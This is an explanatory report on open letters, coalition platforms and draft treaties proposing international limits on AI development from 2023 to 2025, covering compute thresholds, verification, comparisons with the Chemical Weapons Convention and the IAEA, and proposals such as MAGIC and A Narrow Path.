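# Open letters and campaign platforms for an international AI treaty, 2023–2025

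## What treaty campaigns ask for and how a treaty is made

From 2023 to 2025, AI researchers, advocacy groups and human-rights organisations tried to persuade governments to make a treaty that would legally limit how states, and the companies in their territory, build or use artificial intelligence. They disagreed about what the limits should be. Some wanted governments to keep anyone from building the most powerful systems. Others wanted bans on particular uses, such as weapons that select their own targets, or legal protection for people affected by automated decisions.

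The campaigners worked mostly through open letters and coalition platforms. An open letter is a public appeal to governments or companies, signed by named people or organisations. A coalition platform is a set of demands that several organisations publish and campaign for together. Neither has legal force. States make treaties, so a demand can lead to a treaty only if a government takes it up, persuades others to negotiate and accepts a text that its lawyers find workable.

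### Binding and non-binding agreements

Many documents that count as treaties have some other title. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a treaty must be intended to create legal rights and duties, be made between states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, be governed by international law, and be in writing. "Convention" is the usual title for a treaty open to many countries. A protocol is often an addition to an earlier treaty, and it can supply specific duties where the earlier text had only general aims. States did this for the ozone layer, with a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The term "binding instrument" covers treaties under any of these titles.

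A political declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. According to the UN guide, governments often choose the word "declaration" for that reason, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992. But a document called a declaration can still be a treaty, as is the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, has been working on how to tell binding from non-binding agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented the provisional answer of the commission's drafting committee, which depends on whether the participants intended to take on legal obligations. A clause disclaiming such obligations is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not, though other provisions might contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers have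 to weigh the indications case by case. The distinction matters to campaigners because if a government ignores a political declaration, other governments can complain that it broke a promise, but they have no legal claim against it.

### From mandate to entry into force

Treaty-making usually starts with a negotiating mandate, a formal decision by states to begin bargaining over a text. States can discuss a subject for years without one. The voting rule matters a lot because under a consensus rule any one state can block a decision, including the decision to start.

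Negotiators finish by adopting the text, which settles its form and content. At a treaty conference, adoption requires a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. Adoption does not bind any state, and neither does signature if the treaty also requires ratification. A state that signs such a treaty shows that it is willing to continue the process and must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it has not yet accepted the treaty's duties.

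A state accepts a treaty's terms by ratifying it. Between signing and ratifying, a government can get approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Some states attach reservations, which exclude or change particular provisions for themselves. A treaty can prohibit reservations, and where it does not, a reservation must still be compatible with the treaty's purpose.

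A treaty's duties begin to apply when it enters into force, and only to the states that have consented to it. Most multilateral treaties require a set number of ratifications to enter into force, and some also require that a certain category of states be among those ratifying. Such a condition would matter for AI, since a treaty could otherwise enter into force without any of the countries where the leading developers work.

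The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long it can take to make a treaty. According to *Chemical Weapons*, a history from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), states negotiated for 12 years before the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopted the text on 3 September 1992. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification and nearly 17 years after negotiations began. It now has 193 parties, with about 98% of the world's population.

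### Frontier AI, compute and other terms

The most ambitious AI proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, defines it in roughly the same way, as AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced systems. The word "today's" is a problem for lawyers because a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accepts that the frontier moves. It defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or training, and adds that the boundary also shifts with the tools and permissions that people give a model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several rival definitions and concludes that none has general agreement. One entry on its list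 is the view that "frontier AI" is simply hype that draws attention from actual harms to hypothetical ones.

Legislators who want something firmer have turned to training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares FLOP to a stock and FLOPS to a flow. A machine running at one petaFLOPS (10^15 operations a second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP.

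A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model must meet extra duties, or above which nobody may train it. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. A machine running at one petaFLOPS would need about 317 years to perform that many operations, but developers do it in months or less by running many thousands of chips at once. An inspector can, in principle, check how much compute a developer used, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow. The largest probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. A developer might also produce a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. For that reason, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a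 proposal about research papers, would cover models that meet either the EU's figure or an alternative criterion.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A ban on it has to take effect before anyone has built it, so the drafters need an earlier sign to regulate, such as compute or performance on some test, and have to argue that the sign is a good one.

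A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that is to be prohibited in all circumstances. A moratorium is a halt that lasts until stated conditions are met, unlike a pause with an end date, though journalists and campaigners often use the two words interchangeably.

Verification means the processes or tools that give one party to an agreement more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Without it a treaty may never get started, because a state that cannot trust its rivals to limit their AI development may refuse to limit its own, since doing so alone could leave it at a strategic disadvantage (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart think that access, such as letting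 inspectors into data centres, can often make up for this. Much of the difficulty would then be political rather than technical, because governments would have to agree to let the inspectors in.

### Two letters from 2023

Two open letters in the spring of 2023 brought the dangers of advanced AI to front pages and parliaments. Neither called for a treaty, though people sometimes remember them that way.

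The earlier letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, and dated 22 March 2023. The letter's central request was for "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

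The letter gave governments a secondary role: they "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. It also listed measures for developers and policymakers to work on together, including dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarking, auditing, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. A single country could adopt all of these on its own. Neither "treaty" nor "international" appears in the body of the letter, although the institute was familiar with treaties because it already supported arms control for autonomous weapons at the UN.

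Some of the letter's vagueness became apparent within days. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute responded to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said that training compute was a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply to training runs above "some threshold", but it did not name a number. To the worry that other countries would catch up, it replied that six months was too short for that. This answer is reasonable for a six-month pause but gets weaker as the halt gets longer, and a government considering a halt of several years would want its rivals to promise the same. The precedent the institute cited was the 1975 Asilomar conference rather than a treaty. At Asilomar, scientists and government experts drew up rules for recombinant-DNA research after researchers had halted some of their own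 experiments.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and described the request as a "six-month moratorium". By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had 27,565 signatures, but the labs did not pause.

The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from May 2023, was much shorter. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a non-profit, wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and the statement's brevity helped. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who do not appear among the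 prominent signatories of the March letter. The center's longer list of signatories includes a former president of Estonia and a former prime minister of Nepal.

This statement has no addressee and proposes no measure. A "global priority" could mean a treaty, but it could equally mean more research funding or more care by companies. The comparison with nuclear war may have made readers think of arms control, but the signatories did not ask for it. The first open letter to demand a treaty outright did not appear until that October.

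### The clause test

Campaigners can win signatures with a demand that leaves most of the detail open, but treaty negotiators have to settle whom the rule binds, what it forbids, how the parties measure what is forbidden, who checks compliance, what follows a breach, and how the parties can change the rule. In this report, these six questions are called the clause test. The AI campaigns' texts differ a good deal in how many of them they answer.

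Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful test case because it has only five short paragraphs (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article I*). Each state party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations to use them, or to help anyone else do what the convention prohibits. It must also destroy the weapons and production facilities it has, along with any weapons it abandoned in another party's territory, and it may not use riot-control agents as a method of warfare. Article I puts a red line into legal form, but it covers only two of the six questions, and the answers to the others are spread over the rest of the convention.

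| Question | Answer in the convention | Article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does it bind? | Each state party | I |
| What does it forbid? | Having, making, transferring or using chemical weapons, preparing to use them, or helping others to | I |
| How do the parties measure it? | By a definition that combines purpose, type and quantity | II |
| Who checks? | A permanent organisation, using states' own declarations and inspections | III, VIII and IX, among others |
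| What follows a breach? | Loss of rights under the convention, collective measures, or referral to the UN | XII |
| How can the parties change it? | By amendment, if a majority of all parties votes in favour and none against | XV |

Binding states looks odd for AI, since companies build most of the systems. The convention covers private actors indirectly. Article VII requires each state to impose the same prohibitions, through its criminal law, on people and firms in its territory. An AI treaty would probably need a similar provision.

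A treaty's prohibitions can also be too narrow. UNODA notes that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to develop, produce and stockpile them. Many states also reserved the right to use them in retaliation or against countries outside the protocol. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention closed those gaps by banning development, production and stockpiling as well as use, "under any circumstances".

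Measurement was harder because some of the chemicals are ordinary industrial goods, such as the commercial chlorine that armies put into shells in the First World War. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. AI has the same problem of mixed uses, perhaps in a worse form, since the same model can serve a hospital and a weapons designer. A compute threshold doesn't depend on purpose, which makes it easier to check but cruder.

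The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with the convention. A new party must send it declarations within 30 days of the convention's entry into force for that state, according to the guide to the articles in the OPCW's *Article I*. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, but this did not cover undeclared weapons or the use of chemical weapons. After chemical attacks in Syria, a joint UN and OPCW body identified those responsible in six cases, but the Security Council could not agree to extend the body's mandate, and it shut down in November 2017. In June 2018 the convention's parties gave the OPCW's secretariat the power to identify the perpetrators in Syria. Even with a strong inspectorate, the question of who may assign blame remained unsettled for two decades after the treaty took effect.

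The rules for amending a treaty get little attention in open letters, but they may be among the more important ones for AI. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment needs the consent of all the parties. If negotiators had written a figure such as 10^25 FLOP into the main text of a treaty in 2023, and ratification had taken as long as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the figure would have been out of date before the treaty took effect. That convention has a quicker procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes, and an AI treaty could put its numbers in an annex with a similar procedure.

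## The October 2023 open letter for an AI treaty

*Urging an International AI Treaty* came out on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Unlike the two letters from the spring, it explicitly called for governments worldwide to develop and ratify a treaty. The signatories wanted the treaty to reduce potentially catastrophic risks from misuse of AI, its wider effects on society and loss of human control. It was also meant to stop the "unchecked escalation" of AI capabilities while keeping the technology's benefits.

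### The organisers, the signatories and a survey

The letter's organisers knew more about forecasting and computer security than about diplomacy. Tolga Bilge, who led the effort, was a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen and a "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The press release, PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), names four others on the team: Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety; Molly Hickman, a data scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute; Jonathan Mann, a cybersecurity architect; and Siméon Campos, a co-founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI.

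The press release highlights twelve signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Yi Zeng, a Chinese specialist in AI governance who had recently briefed the UN Security Council. Bart Selman, a former president of the main American AI association, also signed, as did the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Two others had ties to leading developers. Victoria Krakovna was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Their signatures did not commit either company to anything, and the twelve include none of the chief executives who had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May. Muehlhauser, Campos and another of the twelve, Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture, are also listed two years later in the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*.

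The organisers slightly overstated a survey result when they wrote that half of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts had surveyed researchers who published at two large machine-learning conferences, and 48% of those who answered gave *at least* a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. "Nearly half gave at least 10%" would have been accurate and almost as alarming. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 10%, so the share strictly above 10% was presumably smaller. The median answer was 5%, and only about one in six of the researchers contacted had replied. AI Impacts ran a larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, and found that between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

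### Four components, or three

The letter proposes four components for the treaty:

- compute thresholds that apply worldwide, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve;
- a "CERN for AI Safety", a joint laboratory where countries would pool resources and expertise;
- access to safe models through APIs, the interfaces by which a customer's software sends requests to a model running on someone else's computers;
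- an international commission to monitor compliance.

The press release includes only three of the letter's proposals, omitting the APIs. It calls the compute thresholds "globally established limits" and doesn't mention lowering them, so a journalist relying on it alone would have described a fixed cap. It also contains the campaign's most immediate request, that governments use the summit to set up a working group to draw up a blueprint for the treaty.

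Neither text makes clear whether the compute threshold is a ceiling or a trigger for extra duties. The phrase "limits on the amount of computation that can be used", in the press release, sounds like a ceiling. But Bengio said in the same press release that companies building systems beyond some level of compute should be "demonstrably safe", which would let them continue if they could prove safety. A government could have endorsed either reading and claimed to agree with the letter. The letter also doesn't give a number for the threshold.

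The definition of training is also unsettled. In their review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note a disagreement over whether to count only pre-training, the initial and traditionally the largest phase, or also later phases and the compute used to run the model. The distinction matters more now than in 2023 because developers have since made large gains from later training and from letting models reason longer before answering.

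### How far a cap would have to fall

The procedure for lowering the thresholds is the most technically informed part of the letter. Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year, so a fixed cap permits increasingly capable models. If the compute needed shrinks by a factor *r* each year, a cap that starts at *C* must fall to *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years to hold the permitted capability constant.

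Nobody knows *r* with any precision. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If *r* is 10, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^21 in three years. It would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^23 if *r* is 2 and to 8 × 10^18 if *r* is 50, a difference of more than a factor of 15,000.

Other researchers have published estimates near both ends of the range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gain at about 2.1 times a year. The high estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The table shows what each estimate would mean for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how long a one-petaFLOPS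 machine would take to use up the allowance. One petaFLOPS is roughly the peak speed of a single leading AI chip from 2023.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | Cap after three years | Time at one petaFLOPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (starting point) | 10^24 FLOP | about 32 years |
| 2.1× | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | about 10^23 FLOP | about 3.4 years |
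| 10× | Epoch AI | 10^21 FLOP | about 12 days |
| 60× | MIRI | about 5 × 10^18 FLOP | about 80 minutes |

On Ho's best guess, inspectors who began by looking for training runs on hundreds or thousands of chips would, three years later, be looking for one chip running for a couple of weeks. In practice the run would take longer, since chips do not sustain their peak speed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that compute-based governance would probably stop working if algorithmic progress continued unchecked, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Barnett would therefore restrict some research as well, and thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require this. The letter's four components do not include limits on research. The signatories may well have left them out on purpose, since limits on what scientists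 may study are harder to win support for than limits on computers.

The estimates deserve some suspicion, as Ho acknowledges. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to measure progress over many years. The MIRI estimate takes models that reached some capability level with less compute than any before them, fits a line at each level, and averages the slopes with subjective weights. The lines are noisy because there are so few models at each level. Most estimates also miss gains from the later phases of training, which would make the true rate higher.

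A cap could itself change the rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gain, measured logarithmically, to changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. Ho cites a comparison from the paper in which a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds generally, much of the measured progress came from training bigger models, and a treaty that kept models small would slow the erosion of its own threshold.

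That would be good news for the letter, but it is weak evidence on which to base a treaty clause. The paper's experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, and its results for up to 10^23 are extrapolated. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Some of that data comes from stronger models. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A compute cap would do little to stop such gains as long as developers had a stronger model to use for training.

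Whatever the rate, someone has to decide when to lower the cap. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. At a tenfold yearly gain, a conference of the parties that met once a year would find its cap ten times too loose at each meeting. Domestic rules have delegated the decision. The EU's AI Act leaves revisions to the AI Office, and President Biden's 2023 executive order left them to the Secretary of Commerce. States would have to trust an international body a good deal to give it the same power, because each revision could make some of their companies' plans illegal.

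### The laboratory and the safe models

Governments founded CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, by treaty in 1954. It is an attractive model because its members together built machines that few could have afforded alone. Marcus, who had been calling for a CERN for AI since 2017, was pleased that the letter included the idea.

The letter gives the laboratory two jobs, safety research and "safe AI development". Safety research is fairly uncontroversial, since a public institute could do it alongside private companies without taking anything from them. But if the laboratory also builds advanced models while companies keep building theirs, it becomes another competitor. If it alone may build them, the treaty takes away the most valuable part of several large companies' business, and governments have to agree on where the laboratory is located and who commands it. CERN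 never faced this problem because it has no monopoly on particle accelerators. CERN's founding convention also requires it to make its results generally available and stay out of military work, whereas an AI laboratory holding the world's most capable models would have to guard them closely.

The APIs were meant to make this tolerable for countries without advanced models of their own. According to the letter, access to safe models would reduce the incentive to race. This is plausible for a government that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, but less so for one that wants it for its armed forces or fears losing access in a dispute with the host country.

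APIs have a practical advantage over releasing a model for download, because the host can withdraw access later. Nobody can recall released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models total about a terabyte, small enough to copy easily, and that a state might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. But APIs also weaken the compute thresholds, because users can train a smaller model on a strong model's answers, much as DistilBERT learned from BERT. The treaty would need rules about what customers may do with the outputs, and a way to enforce them.

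The letter proposes keeping these models' capabilities within "estimated safe limits". Those limits are difficult to estimate. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science, in which changing a prompt can noticeably alter a model's score. They quote the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A treaty could still require tests and action on bad results, but passing the tests would not guarantee that a model was harmless, although the word "safe" suggests it would.

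### A commission like the IAEA

The letter describes the compliance commission in a single line. The press release calls its role "similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)", the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, later used this popular comparison to argue for a treaty-based AI organisation that would monitor compliance, building on China's July 2025 proposal.

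The best argument for the comparison is that inspectors in both fields can track something physical. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, so an inspectorate would at least know which sites to inspect first.

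The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker when it comes to what inspectors would count. A nuclear bomb needs a certain amount of enriched uranium or plutonium. That amount does not shrink tenfold every year, as the computing power needed for a given AI capability might, and uranium cannot be copied like software. An IAEA inspector's count of a country's nuclear material therefore stays useful, whereas an AI inspector who has accounted for all the large data centres may find that the threshold has fallen and smaller ones now matter too.

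The politics also differ. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, and inspections fall mainly on the other states. Most of the leading AI developers are in two of those five, the United States and China, so an AI commission would have to inspect countries that are largely exempt from nuclear inspections. The IAEA also cannot punish violations. It can report them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China hold vetoes.

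The signatories wanted the commission and the prohibitions to be established together, whereas the IAEA existed before the treaty that made its inspections famous. A UN conference approved the agency's statute in 1956, and its mandate expanded under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Starting with a weaker body and giving it more power later might be easier, though twelve years is a long time in AI development.

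One signatory, Geoffrey Odlum, did have relevant experience as a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Odlum called the proposal "feasible, practical, and achievable" and said that only political will was lacking. Odlum cited the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that treaties can set verifiable rules for dangerous technologies. The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor example because it has no inspectorate, the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it, and negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001. Biology may also resemble AI more than nuclear physics does, because the equipment is widespread and most of the research has peaceful uses.

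### The companion draft

Bilge was also lead author on a model text, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, described in the press release as "a first attempt" at a concrete blueprint. It is more specific than the letter and includes both kinds of threshold, ceilings and triggers.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Development above that would move to a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would also research safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend). The draft prohibits development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission would oversee the treaty. The draft therefore gives a name or a number to three of the letter's components. The joint laboratory would be the natural host for the safe APIs, since it would be the only lawful developer of models above the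 lower threshold.

These limits were strict even in 2023. OpenAI had used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the draft would have barred companies from developing models of that size. The absolute prohibition began just above outside estimates for GPT-4, which are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and was close to the limit the Future of Life Institute's letter had proposed in March. Other drafts from that period set their first threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) took some principles from Bilge's text.

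If the parties had lowered both figures tenfold a year, the prohibition would now begin at 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Three years earlier, companies could still have used more compute than that to train models outside the joint laboratory. Anyone using the draft as a model today would need to change its numbers.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard Figure* (2023) assessed 17 texts, including company policies, laws and a few manifestos, against 12 criteria. The letter met eight and the draft eleven. The draft gained points for requiring developers to register their systems, submit to outside audits, prove safety in advance and accept liability for harm. The letter and the draft were among only four texts that limited compute.

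Some of the scoring is odd. The letter gets credit for numerical limits on risk, although none of its four components includes a number. The draft gets no such credit, although it does have numbers, for compute. A text also scores a point for not exempting military AI, even if it never mentions the subject. The institute was hardly a neutral judge, since three of its co-founders, Krakovna, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, had signed the letter. Still, the four criteria on which the draft improved cover the sort of thing negotiators would need and the letter had left open.

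### The summit and the working group

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit issued a political declaration in which they agreed to identify AI risks of shared concern and to build policies based on those risks. They did not set up the working group or commit to negotiating a treaty.

The letter was published two days before the summit opened, which can't have helped, because diplomats usually settle the text of a summit declaration before their ministers arrive. Tegmark and Leahy were among the roughly 100 people invited, but summit guests cannot add items to the agenda.

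Governments were also adopting measures that needed no ratification. On the day the letter appeared, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Britain and the United States set up national AI safety institutes. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, the American institute was to focus on implementing policy, while the British one would do research and share its findings worldwide. Scholefield and colleagues cite several researchers who expected geopolitical rivalry and slow ratification to rule out a treaty for years, and who preferred to strengthen existing voluntary arrangements.

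The summit did lead to one international project that may help a future treaty, the *International AI Safety Report*. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that progress on climate change and biodiversity required a shared scientific understanding, and the report was an attempt to provide one for AI. Bengio chaired it, and 33 countries contributed to the January 2025 edition.

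## Treaty proposals from ControlAI, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory

Andrea Miotti, of the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil also published a treaty proposal for the Bletchley Park summit in October, the same month as the open letter. They followed this policy paper with a complete treaty text in November. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, and the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, later produced their own treaty designs. ControlAI and PauseAI want to halt the development of the most powerful models now. The Existential Risk Observatory would let development continue under supervision until government testers judged the risk unacceptable.

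### The 2023 treaty text

Miotti and Wasil's "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" sorts AI systems by the compute used to build them. Below the "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers can continue as before. Between that and the "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, they must show that they follow safeguards such as information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, each state must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems by both civilians and armed forces.

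The treaty goes much further than a freeze because it also covers "possession and use". OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 with about twenty times the permitted compute, so a state that joined in 2023 would have had to take GPT-4, on sale since March, off the market. The treaty also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever the compute used, but gives no test for either. It defines human-level AI as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and a lawyer could argue that chatbots already on sale meet that definition.

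The text's definition of FLOP also leaves a loophole, because it counts only 32-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in 32 binary digits. Developers do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because it is faster, so on a literal reading most of their arithmetic would not count towards the threshold.

The treaty does not create an enforcement agency, but states would promise to negotiate one to verify compliance, study how to control powerful AI and adjust both thresholds. In the meantime, they would report their own large concentrations of AI chips and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold. Annual meetings are probably too infrequent, given how fast algorithms improve, and the text does not specify what majority could change the threshold. It also does not define how many chips make a "large concentration", as a commenter on *International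 treaty for global compute caps*, a forum post of the draft, pointed out. States would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, whereas the most detailed draft treaty, outlined in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), also provides for sanctions.

The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could bring it into force, even if neither had any AI developers. A party could leave on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A rival's secret training run would surely count as such an event. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

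Wasil, who worked on the draft with Miotti, announced it and asked for follow-up work to strengthen it.

### A consortium with a monopoly

The policy paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), was more definite about who should be in charge. It proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI.) MAGIC would set and enforce both thresholds, and it would be the only organisation allowed to develop AI above 10^24 FLOP. Its researchers would come from all the member countries, hold security clearances, and work in closed facilities on an isolated network.

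MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", an emergency procedure in which officials watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and contact the developer or its data-centre provider to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Governments would practise this every few months. In one suggested drill, officials learn that a new way of prompting ChatGPT helps users carry out serious cyberattacks, and they get OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. This is one of the more practical ideas in the paper because a government could hold such a drill without a treaty, though the procedure would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

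The timetable was very optimistic. One major country would impose a domestic cap on training compute and draft a treaty, a second summit would consider the draft six months after Bletchley, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. Members would pressure non-members with sanctions and controls on chip exports. No country had imposed a cap by the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. That summit produced voluntary commitments from companies.

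### Whether a joint laboratory should be exempt

The treaty text does not mention MAGIC or exempt anyone from the cap, although the same two people wrote both documents within weeks of each other. Readers disagreed about which version was better.

Miotti defends the exemption by arguing that somebody has to work out how to control advanced AI, and that an institution without competitors can do so most safely. Its researchers could take their time because companies would be held below the cap. The exemption might also help with recruitment, since Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that joint research projects could attract technical talent to the institutions overseeing an agreement. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, similarly proposes confining very high-risk AI to an international laboratory. Even the laboratory could not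 develop AI that posed an extreme risk until adequate safety measures existed.

The commenter on the forum post called exempting MAGIC from the cap "a very bad idea". The commenter argued that a cap is needed because nobody, whether OpenAI or an international body, knows how to build such systems safely. If the threshold were so low that exceeding it would be safe, countries would want to exceed it for their own important projects. If exceeding it might be unsafe, MAGIC should not do it either. The commenter also thought that people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but not one that reserved the dangerous work for a more responsible group. Scholefield and colleagues rejected the exemption in their own treaty proposal without giving a reason.

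The commenter's argument assumes that the danger depends only on the system, not on who builds it. But a laboratory that isn't racing can stop a training run to investigate odd behaviour, while a company about to lose its lead might not. An exempt consortium would therefore probably be safer than the current competition, but not necessarily safe, and Miotti's premise is that the technology could cause human extinction.

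Miotti says that MAGIC could develop powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. If researchers can get that evidence by studying models below the cap, MAGIC doesn't need an exemption until they have it. But if they must build larger models to get it, MAGIC needs the exemption from the start, and the commenter's objection applies in full.

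### ControlAI's turn to licensing

*A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is a longer plan for keeping anyone from developing superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the first phase, countries pass laws and set up institutions to prevent AI that nobody can control. In the second, international institutions keep rogue developers and rivalry between states from undermining those measures. In the third, scientists work on the foundations for powerful AI that stays under human control. Bilge had led the October 2023 letter, so the plan combined two of the earliest treaty campaigns.

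The first phase includes licences for large models and a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. To spare ordinary software, the ban covers only "found systems", which developers produce through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. But nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, fits that definition. On a strict reading, an engineer who asked a chatbot to fix some training code would violate the ban.

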